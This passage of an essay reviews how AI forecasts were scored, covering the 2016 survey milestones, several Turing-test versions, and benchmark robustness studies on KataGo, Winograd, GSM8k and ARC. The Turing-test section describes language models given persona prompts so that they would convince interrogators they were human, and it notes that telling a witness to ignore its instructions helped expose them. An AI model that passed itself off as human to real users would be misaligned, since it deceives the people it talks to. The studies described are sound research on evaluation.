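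The essay item required high grades in a high-school history class and a pass from plagiarism detectors. Levermore judged it unmet in February 2023. In the discussion under *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, a reader describes giving a history teacher a ChatGPT essay on the survey's example topic, whaling and the industrial revolution. The teacher gave it 5 out of 9, a strong pass but not a high grade. Levermore thought that GPT-4, a more capable model released that March, probably did meet the wording. Alexander dates the essay task to 2023, the same year as the median forecast.

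### Scoring the whole list

Levermore judged that 10 of the 32 tasks had happened by February 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 15, and estimated that respondents had expected about 9. To allow for the definition of "feasible", Levermore compared what laboratories had publicly done by February 2023 with the forecasts for February 2022, five and a half years after the survey.

Levermore also calculated an average Brier score for all the tasks. Each respondent group had given dates for only three probabilities, so Levermore used the highest one whose date had passed. A task with a 10% chance by 2021 and a 50% chance by 2026 therefore counted as a 10% forecast. It added 0.81 to the total if it happened and 0.01 if it did not. This rounding penalizes respondents, since their real probability was often higher.

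Levermore first published a Brier score of 0.19, then changed two judgments after comments from readers, marking StarCraft as unmet and explaining moves as met. The number of tasks met stayed at 10, but the score rose to 0.21. The StarCraft change didn't affect the score, because a 50% forecast adds 0.25 either way. The whole increase came from explaining moves, which now added 0.81 instead of 0.01.

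The score is therefore quite sensitive to how individual items are judged. If the essay and Atari items also counted as met, it would be 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% to everything. Nobody could have known in advance that 31% of the tasks would be met, but someone who gave every task that chance would also have scored 0.21, so the score gives little evidence that researchers knew which tasks would come first.

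The score is more useful for checking whether the forecasts were too early or too late overall. Levermore recalculated it with every forecast 1.5 times further away, which gave 0.27, and 1.5 times nearer, which gave 0.29. Both are worse than the score for the actual forecasts, so on these judgments the respondents did not lean strongly towards dates that were too early or too late. Alexander's count gave a similar result, with six tasks achieved earlier than expected and six later.

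Zhang and colleagues found that only two milestones, Atari and poker, had happened by January 2022, far fewer than Levermore's ten. The 2016 respondents had expected 3.92 (95% interval 1 to 7), so the shortfall is within the range of chance. Levermore's count covers 13 more months, including the release of ChatGPT, which explains part of the difference. But on Alexander's dates, four of Levermore's ten had happened by the end of 2021, and Zhang and colleagues counted only one of those four, poker. The expected numbers also differ, possibly because Zhang and colleagues counted fewer of the tasks.

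The 2022 survey makes the good result from 2016 look partly lucky. Alexander found that nine tasks happened earlier than its respondents expected and none later. Three of the nine had happened before the survey went out. Respondents still predicted the poker milestone for 2027, eight years after Pluribus. Alexander and the other scorers judged that ChatGPT then met five more within about three months, though the median forecasts for these had been four to ten years.

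In both surveys, respondents tended to place tasks that sounded easy about three years away and moderately hard ones five to ten years away. Alexander suggests they were choosing a number of years that sounded reasonable. If so, they paid limited attention to the detailed wording, and a small mismatch between the wording and the event may not have changed their dates much.

These verdicts stop in 2023, and AI has improved so much since then that some of the 22 tasks Levermore marked as unmet have probably been met. The first set of fixed-date answers, for 2026, can now be scored too, but whoever scores them will have to settle the same disputes about wording again.

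### A forecaster who scored himself literally

Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, published a set of forecasts in January 2017 and scored them a year later. One gave a 60% chance that deep learning would bring progress in StarCraft, to be tested by whether one of the top three programs in an annual competition used the technique. The program that finished fourth used it. Deep learning had also made progress on parts of the game, so Brundage could have argued that the broader forecast was right, but scored it "barely false".

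Counting the StarCraft forecast as true would have lowered Brundage's Brier score for 12 forecasts only from 0.22 to 0.21. Brundage also gave a 70% chance to superhuman play at Montezuma's Revenge, and scored it false because the one very high result was not repeatable. All the mistakes overestimated progress, though several forecasts set no upper limit and so could not have been wrong by underestimating it.

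Taking the wording literally also helped Brundage, and by much more. Three of his forecasts gave ranges for the best average Atari scores. The program Ape-X reached a median of 434%, inside the predicted range of 400% to 500%, but it used far more computing power than earlier programs. With resources similar to theirs, the best median was 223%. The Atari researcher Marc Bellemare, whom Brundage consulted, thought all three forecasts would be false if programs were compared using equal resources. Brundage's score would then have been 0.31, worse than chance. He counted the forecasts as true because they did not mention computing power.

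Numerical thresholds are less open to dispute. In Epoch AI's review of forecasts for 2025, the median forecast for SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, was 88% and the result was 80.9%. For RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine learning problems, the median forecast was 1.1 and the result was 1.13. Descriptive criteria are harder to apply. *Hurtling through 2026* reviews ten predictions from January 2026 and reports that even a forecast about getting an AI-written paper into a top mathematics journal was more ambiguous than it had seemed.

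### Which way the mismatches lean

In the table, "looser" means that the result people point to required less than the survey's wording.

| Task | Result | Compared with the wording | Timing against the plain median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari | Agent57, 2020 | Equal, unless "all" means every game | About 6 years early |
| Poker | Pluribus, 2019 | Slightly looser | On time |
| StarCraft | AlphaStar, 2019 | Looser on opponents and input, stricter on speed | Over a year early if it counts, over a year late if not |
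| Go with human practice | AlphaGo, 2016 | Much looser | AlphaGo came before the survey; unmet in February 2023 |
| Angry Birds | No public win by early 2023 | Stricter, if "feasible" has to mean publicly done | At least 2 years late |
| Python code | Language models, 2021 | Looser, if "given only" covers training | About 5 years early |
| History essay | ChatGPT, early 2023 | Looser on grades | On time |

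When people match a famous result to one of these items from memory, they usually credit AI with more than it did, so the milestone seems to have been reached earlier than it was. The error runs in the opposite direction for Angry Birds, because the survey asked what laboratories could do and scorers can see only what laboratories have published.

Some milestones look less early when checked against their written wording, most clearly StarCraft and Go. Agent57 was still several years early, and most of the early language tasks, unlike the Python item, do not depend on a disputed phrase. Scorers who tried to apply the wording across the whole 2016 list found about as many late tasks as early ones, with AI ahead of the forecasts in language and coding and behind them in games and robotics.

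## Conversation tests of different strictness

Each item in the 2016 survey had a single wording. The Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in typed conversation, has several versions, some far harder than others. People published the main versions, with predicted dates for machines passing them, before ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

### Turing's prediction

In *Computing machinery and intelligence*, Turing (1950) described a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and has to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's place. In the version that researchers now treat as standard, the interrogator talks to a human and a machine and has to pick the human.

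Turing predicted that by about 2000, computers would play the imitation game well enough to fool "an average interrogator" at least 30% of the time after five minutes of questioning.

Turing's 30% figure was a forecast of progress, but later organizers have used it as a pass mark. His own test compared the machine's results with those of a game in which an interrogator tries to tell a man from a woman. If interrogators choose wrongly in 40% of those games, the machine has to fool them in 40% of its games too.

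### Three later versions

From 1991, the American businessman Hugh Loebner funded the Loebner Prize, a yearly contest that awarded a bronze medal to the most humanlike program. Nobody won the silver medal, for passing in text alone, or the gold, for also handling sound and images. According to *How would we evaluate if an AI is an AGI?*, silver required a program to convince judges that the human was the machine. The contest stopped after 2019. On the forecasting platform Metaculus, five forecasters answered *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI*, and their median forecast was July 2031. The question has since closed as ambiguous.

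In April 2002 the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor agreed on rules for a bet on whether a machine will pass the Turing test by the end of 2029. Kurzweil bet that one will. Under the rules, published as *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002), three judges each interview one computer and three people for two hours apiece, for a total of 24 hours.

The computer must meet two conditions to pass. First, at least two of the three judges must call it human. Second, the judges rank the four candidates from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human), and the computer's median rank must equal or exceed that of at least two of the people. If the judges rank it 2, 3 and 3, its median is 3, so it meets the second condition only if at least two of the people have medians of 3 or lower.

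A session consists of at least three such trials, but the rules don't specify how many the computer must pass. Suppose the judges cannot tell the computer from the people and it passes 60% of trials. It would pass at least one of three trials 94% of the time, but all three only 22% of the time. A committee with one member from each side and a third in the middle will write the detailed procedures and could set the required number.

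The fourth version is part of a larger test. On Metaculus, Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, asked for the date of a single system that could do four things:

- pass a Turing test at the level of the Loebner silver medal;
- score at least 90% on the Winograd test of pronouns;
- reach the 75th percentile in the mathematics part of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, from images of the pages;
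- explore all 24 rooms of Montezuma's Revenge after less than 100 hours of play.

The blog post *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021) gives a median of 2036, apparently for this question, with half the probability between 2029 and 2059. It describes the task as easier than full human-level intelligence, but adds that a system would need "some kind of impressive general intelligence" to succeed in such different areas. This pairs a bridging assumption with a date, which none of the late chess and Go forecasts did. However, the date comes from the crowd of forecasters, who may not have based it on the blogger's assumption.

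| Version | Judges | Conversation | Pass mark | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1950 | Average interrogators | 5 minutes | Fools them at least 30% of the time | About 2000 |
| Loebner silver medal | Contest panel | Varied by year | Judges take the human for the machine | 2031 (five forecasters) |
| Kurzweil–Kapor bet, 2002 | Three, chosen by a committee | 2 hours per candidate | Fools two judges and ranks at least level with two people | By the end of 2029 (Kurzweil) |
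| Weakly general AI, 2020 | As for Loebner silver | As for Loebner silver | Loebner silver level, plus three other tasks | 2036 (median in 2021) |

### Eugene Goostman

In June 2014 the organizers of an event in London announced that a chatbot named Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test. In five-minute conversations, it had convinced 33% of the judges that it was human, above the organizers' threshold of 30%. Kastrenakes reported in *Google futurist Ray Kurzweil and other experts say chatbot didn’t pass Turing* that the program pretended to be a 13-year-old writing in a second language. This gave judges an innocent explanation for odd English and gaps in knowledge.

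Kurzweil was among those who objected. According to The Daily Dot, he thought a program was likely to fool naive judges in so short a time. In a statement on his website, he wrote of an "era of premature announcements" and repeated his view that the test, with the right rules, was the right way to assess human-level intelligence.

However, five minutes and inexperienced judges were roughly the conditions in Turing's prediction. If the judges were typical, Goostman reached the level Turing had forecast, 14 years late. But it was far from indistinguishable from a person. As The Daily Dot pointed out, it also did not settle the bet, which requires fooling two of three judges in much longer interviews.

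### Jones and Bergen's experiments

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego, began with a simpler design in which each interrogator talks to one partner and decides whether it is a human or a machine. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023) describes a test on a public website. Interrogators judged GPT-4 human in 49.7% of games when it was given its most successful instructions, compared with 66% for people and 22% for ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) reports a controlled experiment in which interrogators judged GPT-4 human 54% of the time and people 67%. The published version of that paper (Jones, Rathi and colleagues, 2025) added a replication in which the rates were 77% for GPT-4o and 71% for people.

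Turing's three-player design is harder for a machine to pass because the interrogator can compare it directly with a person and knows that exactly one of the two is a machine. Interrogators identified older language models in such tests more than 90% of the time.

*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reported the first success with this design. Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology undergraduates and, separately, 158 people through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research. Each person played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as the human witness. The journal version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), adds a longer test.

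The interrogator saw two chat windows side by side and had five minutes to decide which witness was human. Messages were limited to 300 characters, and the machines' replies were delayed briefly according to the length of the reply. A typical conversation contained eight messages, so the interrogator sent each witness about four.

Jones and Bergen gave the models one of two sets of instructions. The basic version told the model it was in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator it was human, and supplied recent news and other background. The persona version also told it to behave like an introverted 19-year-old who knew internet culture and used slang. They chose this persona, and the models GPT-4.5 and LLaMa-3.1-405B, after trying five prompts and seven models.

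The table shows how often interrogators picked the machine as the human. If they were guessing, the figure would be about 50%.

| System | Undergraduates | Prolific | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
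| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

ELIZA served as a check that interrogators were paying attention. If they had been guessing throughout, it would have scored about 50%, so its low score shows that they could recognize a weak machine. Against GPT-4.5 with the persona, they did significantly worse than chance in both groups.

In the combined results, all the models except GPT-4o also met Turing's 70% ceiling, even without the persona, because interrogators picked them as the human at least 30% of the time. Among undergraduates, though, both models without the persona narrowly missed it. ELIZA, a 1960s program, fooled the Prolific group in 20 of 73 games and would have met the ceiling with two more wins. Meeting the ceiling is therefore a very weak sign of intelligence.

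Jones and Bergen's figures in *Large language models pass the Turing test* (2025) don't support one forum reader's objection that ELIZA had passed by such a definition in 1966. They also can't show how ELIZA would have done in 1966, because some interrogators picked it as the human for seeming too rude or sarcastic to be an AI, an impression that depends on having used polite modern chatbots.

### What the interrogators asked

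Turing expected a wide-ranging examination. His sample questions include requests for a sonnet, a sum and a chess move. Asked to add 34957 and 70764, the machine pauses for about 30 seconds before giving an answer that is too low by 100. The delay and the error are probably deliberate, since a quick and correct answer would give a computer away.

Interrogators in the experiments mostly made small talk, asking about daily life or personal details in 61% of games and testing knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They most often based their verdicts on style, such as a typo or a natural turn of phrase. Verdicts based on a witness not knowing something were among the most accurate. Saying strange things or telling the witness to ignore its instructions worked best, but few interrogators tried either.

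Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures how humanlike a machine seems rather than how intelligent it is. A model can beat real people if it fits interrogators' idea of a human better than those people do. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen adds that the models can appear human but are less able to work out for themselves how to do so.

The persona resembles Goostman's teenage character, and critics could dismiss both as tricks. Jones and Bergen reply that every program needs instructions, and that a model with none would identify itself as an AI. They also argue that superficial tricks alone cannot win a three-player game, because the machine has to seem more human than a real person. This second reply is less convincing, because a well-chosen style might be enough to do that over eight short messages, and nobody told the human witnesses to act a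 part. Jones and Bergen suggest that people might have matched GPT-4.5 if they had also played the slangy 19-year-old.

### Longer conversations and better judges

Jones and Bergen ran 396 games of exactly fifteen minutes with 205 people from Prolific to test whether five minutes was too short. They used GPT-5 with the same persona because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5. Interrogators picked GPT-5 as the human 59% of the time, LLaMa 56% and ELIZA 17%. The conversations were nearly three times as long, but people still could not reliably identify either language model.

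LLaMa had scored 65% with the five-minute Prolific group, so its score may have fallen somewhat, but the difference is small enough to be chance (about 1.6 standard errors). The results at fifteen minutes don't show whether results at two hours would be the same or much worse.

The evidence on expert judges is also unclear. In the 2023 study, people who knew more about language models or had played more games were better at spotting the machine, but in the three-player experiments, knowledge of language models made no consistent difference. The participants were volunteers who rated their own knowledge, and Jones and Bergen leave tests with recruited experts, or tests lasting an hour or more, to future work.

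Nobody appears to have held a session under the bet's rules, and neither side has publicly conceded. The bet's page, *Bet 1* (2002), lists stakes of $20,000 for charity and no winner. Metaculus forecasters have mostly favoured Kurzweil. The forecast on Barnett's (2020) question about this exact bet, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, was 85% by October 2025. The median forecast on a separate question about a "long, informed, adversarial" test (Metaculus, 2022) was May 2029, also as of October 2025.

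Some commenters on a prediction market, *AGI When?*, doubt that a machine will ever pass in the bet's format, because no developer will train a model to lie for so long. Others say judges might identify a machine because it is obviously cleverer than a person. Either way, Kapor could win even if machines had every ability the test was meant to reveal, and the definitional gap would be negative. Turing anticipated part of this problem. He accepted as "a very strong" objection that a machine might fail because it thinks quite differently from a person, but he answered that nobody need worry about this if a machine played the imitation game well.

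The four-part Metaculus question remains open too. Its forecasts have moved both ways, as copies of the page from different dates show:

| Date of forecast | Median for weakly general AI | Median for the stricter "general AI" question |
|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | 2036 | – |
| December 2024 | December 2026 | – |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| June 2026 | June 2028 | February 2033 |
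| October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

The 2024 date comes from Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, and the two from 2026 come from lists of questions that Metaculus published, one in June and the other by October. In the eighteen months to June 2026, the median forecast moved eighteen months later, so the expected wait did not get shorter while models were improving quickly.

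The most likely explanation is that nobody is running the test. The Loebner contest no longer exists, and no laboratory has much reason to put one system through all four tasks. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) calls the conversation part the hardest of the four because it is the only one in which someone actively tries to make the system fail. As with Angry Birds, a forecaster has to estimate when someone will run the test as well as when machines will be able to pass it.

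### Late for Turing, early for Kurzweil

GPT-4.5's result in 2025 looks about 25 years late compared with Turing's date of about 2000, but four years early compared with Kurzweil's date of 2029. If Goostman's 2014 result counts, the milestone came about 14 years after Turing's date.

The second comparison is wrong because it takes the date from one version of the test and the pass from another. Kurzweil's 2029 deadline was for a test with two-hour interviews, which no machine has passed. A pass now would be at most about three years early by his forecast. It would be earlier still by the standard of Kapor, who expected no machine to pass by 2029.

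Turing's forecast also specified a computer with a storage capacity of about 10⁹. He defined capacity as the base-two logarithm of the number of states a machine can be in, which is its size in bits, so the figure is about 125 megabytes. At 16 bits each, the 405 billion parameters of LLaMa-3.1-405B need about 6.5 trillion bits, some 6,500 times as much. ELIZA would have fitted easily but fell short of the forecast level. So unless Goostman counts, no machine has yet been shown to do what Turing literally predicted, and his forecast was too optimistic about software as well as about the date.

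If Kurzweil meant human-level intelligence, as the rules of the bet suggest, then C is the date when that intelligence arrived. By Brockman's date of September 2026, it would really be about three years early, whether or not anyone ever holds the test. If Goertzel is right that it has not arrived, it could still come later than Kurzweil forecast.

### Block's argument

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block argued that a machine could pass a Turing test of any fixed length without any intelligence. His machine is an earlier form of Maudlin's lookup table. Programmers write down every sensible conversation that could fit in the time allowed, a huge but finite number, and the machine follows one that matches the conversation so far. In Block's view it would be no more intelligent than a toaster, because all the intelligence in its replies would come from its programmers.

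Block concluded that intelligence depends on how a system produces its behaviour, and not only on the behaviour. The obvious objection is that nobody could build such a machine. Suppose an interrogator chooses among only 1,000 sensible messages each time, which is far too few. The five-minute games typically had four messages from the interrogator, which would need a table of about 1,000⁴, or 10¹², replies. The fifteen-minute games had about eleven, which would need 10³³. Two hours at that pace would need 10²⁶⁴, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

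Block accepted that the machine was impossible in practice, since the argument concerns what intelligence *is*. But the number of replies a machine would have to store does matter when judging real machines. LLaMa is far too small to hold 10³³ replies, so it cannot be using simple lookup to get through a fifteen-minute test. A longer test makes lookup less plausible, but it does not rule out other shortcuts, such as a style that people find humanlike.

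A common reply to Block is that Turing never claimed otherwise. He offered the game as a replacement for "Can machines think?", a question he considered "too meaningless to deserve discussion". A forecast of only how often interrogators will be wrong is right or wrong regardless of what goes on inside the machine. On this reading, the capability Turing had in mind was passing the test itself, so there is no definitional gap, and the milestone came later than he forecast.

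The reply covers only part of what Turing wrote. He also called the game "our criterion for 'thinking'" and made a second forecast, that by the end of the century people would be able to speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted". The philosophers who replied to Chen and colleagues in 2026 were still contradicting such claims, so that forecast is at least 26 years late. The reply doesn't help Kurzweil either, because the rules of the bet say that a computer that passes has demonstrated human-level intelligence, and Block's argument applies directly to that claim.

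### Whether asking for a longer test is the AI effect

Two-hour interviews have been on record since 2002, twelve years before Goostman and 23 before GPT-4.5. The Metaculus question about a long test with informed judges opened in July 2022, four months before ChatGPT. Someone who now says that five minutes is too short is therefore not necessarily raising the standard because a machine has met it.

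Kurzweil had bet on machines, so accepting Goostman's result would have suited him, but he rejected it for reasons that match rules he had signed twelve years earlier. Nobody could attribute that to a wish to keep humans special. The published rules are a weaker defense of other critics, since most of them never agreed to the bet or said in advance how long a test should last.

Researchers have also long doubted the test itself. According to *Passed the Turing Test* (2024), John McCarthy and Claude Shannon in 1956 called "the Turing definition of thinking" a strong criterion. Marvin Minsky, who had worked with both on the 1955 proposal that named the field, said in 2013 that the test was "a joke, sort of". His remark may show a change of mind among AI's founders, but it came before Goostman and well before language models could pass. *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), an article from CHIA,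 a Cambridge University AI centre, notes that researchers largely abandoned the test as a formal benchmark years ago.

In Communications of the ACM, the philosopher Peter Millican says ELIZA "somewhat undermined" the Turing test by showing that people were much easier to deceive than anyone had expected. People who concluded from ELIZA that brief conversations are a poor measure had learned how easily judges are fooled, and they had decades to say so before GPT-4.5.

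Other demands are harder to defend in this way. After the 2025 result, some people argued that a rigorous test should let judges set puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a later version of Chollet's puzzles that were then very hard for language models. Turing did want interrogators to be free to ask about almost anything, but anyone who chooses a task because current machines fail it will have to choose another when machines succeed. By October 2026, Metaculus forecasters expected the best score on ARC-AGI-2 to reach 96.5% before the end of the year.

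## What happened when the tests were changed slightly

A machine that has the ability a test is meant to measure should keep its score when the test changes slightly. BERT failed to do this in Niven and Kao's experiment. Other researchers have since altered better-known tests in Go, everyday language, school mathematics and abstract puzzles.

A drop in score on a slightly changed test shows that the machine lacked some ability at the time. How much this matters for milestones counted as early depends on how long the weakness lasted. If developers fixed it within a year, it adds only about a year to the gap between meeting the milestone as it was counted and meeting it as forecasters meant it.

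### Go against a strange opponent

KataGo, a free Go program, is stronger than the AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) kept the rules of Go but changed KataGo's opponent. They trained a second program, the adversary, by having it play repeatedly against a copy of KataGo that was no longer learning. KataGo had learned by playing itself, so it had practised mostly against sensible moves. The adversary only had to find a way to beat KataGo, however odd.

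The first adversary exploited how games end. Go stops when both players pass, and under KataGo's computer rules a player gets no points for an area that still contains enemy stones, even hopeless ones. The adversary left stones in KataGo's area, and KataGo passed without removing them. This worked in 99.9% of games when KataGo chose its moves without looking ahead. Human players would normally agree that such stones were dead, so the trick is weak evidence of skill at Go. Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing too early and trained another adversary.

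This one won by getting KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounding and capturing it. KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often lowered its estimate only one move before losing the ring. With 4,096 steps of search per move, which makes it much stronger than the best humans, KataGo lost 97% of 1,000 games. With ten million steps, which take over an hour per move on good home hardware, it still lost 72% of 50 games.

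The adversary plays Go badly enough to lose to human amateurs, but it beats KataGo by exploiting a blind spot. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, studied its games and learned to win the same way without a computer's help. PC Gamer's *A human has beat an AI* reports that Pelrine won 14 of 15 games. On a public Go server, Pelrine also beat a top-ranked KataGo bot after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a professional would almost never lose to anyone.

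### Attempts to repair KataGo

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began using positions with such rings to start 0.08% of its practice games. The original adversary soon stopped winning. After Wang and colleagues trained it further, it won 47% of games against the repaired program at 4,096 steps.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three defences. The first was the KataGo developers' own method. The second alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. The third was a new Go program built around a transformer, a type of neural network that processes the whole board together, in case KataGo's focus on small local patches had caused its weakness. They trained new attackers against each defence.

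| Defence | Search steps per move | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Practice on ring positions (KataGo, December 2023) | 512 | 91% |
| More such practice (KataGo, May 2024) | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and repair, cheaper attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and repair, costlier attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The 91% came from a new trick that gets KataGo to give away two stones for no good reason. The other attackers all used rings again, in slightly different shapes that people find no harder to handle. The transformer had the same weakness, so Tseng and colleagues suspect the cause is that these programs practise only against themselves.

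The defences did make attacks harder. The attacker that won 81% of games when the program used 512 steps won only 4% when it used 4,096. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any one known attack took little computing. But some new attackers needed only about a twentieth of the computing that had gone into the programs they beat.

KataGo's weakness goes beyond ordinary human fallibility. Human champions might also have exploitable habits, which go unnoticed because no opponent can practise against a frozen copy of them. But a person who lost a ring of stones this way would probably watch for it in the next game, and Tseng and colleagues say novices can easily learn the defence.

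### What "superhuman" meant

These defeats led one forum writer to argue that *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*. Adam Gleave, who worked on both studies, said in Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?* that the researchers had started using the phrase "typically superhuman". David Wu, who created KataGo, called strong Go programs "superhuman on average" but not "in the worst cases".

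A match in July 2026 fits Wu's description. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1, but he received a two-stone handicap in each game. Lantz writes in *Go Lives* that this is worth roughly one extra move. 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) puts it at about 17 points. It also reports that KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not think during Shin's turns, while Shin had five hours per game. In the second game, Shin chose an opening that used up much of the board early, leaving KataGo less room to catch up. If the best human needs these conditions to win a close match, KataGo is clearly the stronger player in ordinary games.

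Go forecasters such as Hut and Coulom meant strength in ordinary games. AlphaGo lost one of its five games against Lee, so the milestone never required an unbeatable program. After retiring, Lee described Go programs as an "entity that cannot be defeated", according to *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023). Even programs stronger than AlphaGo failed to meet that much stricter standard, since Pelrine beat them.

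### Pronouns and common sense

In 2010 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge as a replacement for the Turing test. It consists of pairs of sentences that differ by one word. One sentence is "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large," and a machine has to say whether the trophy or the suitcase is too large. The other sentence ends in "small" instead, which changes the answer from the trophy to the suitcase.

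The two sentences differ by only one word, so a simple rule such as "choose the nearest noun" gets one right and the other wrong. The challenge used one sentence from each pair, chosen at random, so guessing scores about 50%. People score about 95%. Levesque also ruled out pairs that a machine could solve from word associations. "The racecar zoomed by the school bus because it was going so fast" would not qualify, because "racecar" and "fast" often appear together.

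*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) explains why the test looked so hard. Someone who answers the trophy question seems to use knowledge about size and containers, and other pairs involve gratitude, visibility or how people behave at parties. Ernest Davis, who wrote most of the sentences, and other designers of the challenge assumed that a machine able to reason with such knowledge would know much more. They did not attach a date to this assumption.

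Several researchers doubted early on that a program would need understanding to solve the Winograd Schema Challenge. In February 2011 Douglas Hofstadter wrote to Davis that the challenge would produce "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" for pronouns without any understanding. In 1979 Hofstadter had himself assumed that a program able to beat anyone at chess would need general intelligence. Ed Hovy predicted that a smart graduate student could solve the challenge with the right resources. Kocijan was a graduate student when he built the first system that did much better than chance.

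In a 2016 contest, the best of six systems got 58% on a preliminary set of pronoun questions. In May 2019 Kocijan's system scored 72.5% on the standard set of 273 sentences, and by November another team had reached 90.1%. Both teams took large language models already trained on huge amounts of text and trained them further on similar pronoun questions. The challenge's designers had seen no point in training a program specifically for it, because they wanted to test programs that could already work out pronouns in general.

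Later checks found several faults in the test. Researchers in one study judged that word associations alone were enough to solve 37 of the 273 sentences. In one of these, a tree crashes through a roof and someone has to get "it" repaired. Word associations point to the roof because people talk about repairing roofs much more often than trees. Elazar and colleagues thought the apparent progress came from lenient scoring, cues like these, and training data that supplied some of the knowledge and reasoning. When they changed the task to correct for this, the models' scores dropped significantly. Models that chose the right noun also often failed to give, or even recognize, the right explanation.

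Some small changes mislead people too. In Winograd's original example, city councilmen refused demonstrators a permit because "they feared violence", and readers take "they" to mean the councilmen. If the sentence instead begins with the demonstrators being denied a permit by the council, readers generally think the demonstrators feared violence. The facts are the same, but readers follow the word order instead of common sense. An altered test is therefore fair evidence against a machine only if someone has checked that people still do well on it.

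Kocijan and colleagues, who include three of the challenge's original designers and promoters, conclude that passing the challenge did not show common sense. They point to language models that gave nonsensical answers and transcription software that turned sensible speech into gibberish. These examples date from 2022 or earlier, so they show that AI systems still lacked common sense some years after the test was passed, but not that they lack it now.

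### School mathematics in 2024

By 2024 many language models did well on GSM8k, a public set of school word problems. Because the problems and answers were online, models might have seen them in training. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) describes GSM1k, a set of new problems written to match GSM8k's in style and in how often people could solve them. A model that had learned to solve such problems should get similar scores on both sets.

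These are some of the larger drops:

| Model | Old problems | New problems |
|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7% | 35.7% |
| math-shepherd-mistral-7b-rl | 82.6% | 75.4% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2% | 69.0% |
| gemma-7b | 51.9% | 47.6% |

All four are small models. The drops are too large to be plausibly due to chance, but the models kept most of their skill. Even Yi-6B-Chat kept about four-fifths of its score, whereas BERT had lost everything above guessing. Models that were more likely to reproduce the old problems word for word also tended to drop further, which suggests that these models had partly memorized the problems. The leading models of the time showed little or no drop.

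*GSM-Symbolic* (2024), by researchers at Apple, used old problems as templates and changed the names and numbers. Scores varied between versions of the same problem and generally fell when the numbers changed. Changing the numbers can make a problem harder for people too, as 17 × 23 is harder than 10 × 20.

Adding a clause that looked relevant but didn't affect the answer hurt accuracy more. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are a bit smaller than average. The total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but some models subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Accuracy on problems like this fell by up to 65%, and even the best models did noticeably worse.

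These results describe the models of 2024. In July 2025 AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad on problems written for that year's contest, so memorized problems cannot explain the mathematical ability of the best models since then. But olympiad problems rarely include irrelevant details, so this result does not show that newer models have overcome the weakness with distracting clauses. Citing the 2024 scores to show that the weakness remains would repeat the mistake Bowman complained about in 2022.

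### Abstract puzzles

Each of Chollet's ARC puzzles has its own rule. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The first version of the puzzle set is now called ARC-AGI-1.

*ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) described the ARC-AGI benchmark as five years old and still "unbeaten" on 5 December 2024. That year's contest had raised the best score on the benchmark's hidden puzzles from 33% to 55.5%, against a target of 85%. Later in December, ARC Prize, the organization that runs the tests, announced that OpenAI's model o3 had scored 75.7% within the organization's cost limit and 87.5% with far more computing.

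ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025 with the same kind of grids but harder rules. Its designers removed puzzles that a program could solve by trying huge numbers of possible rules. They had begun work on it in late 2021, according to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), so the stricter standard was not a response to o3. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that the best contest entry of 2025 scored 24.03% under tight computing limits. The most capable commercial models took about a year to approach human level, according to gus1365199 in *Summits and Goalposts*.

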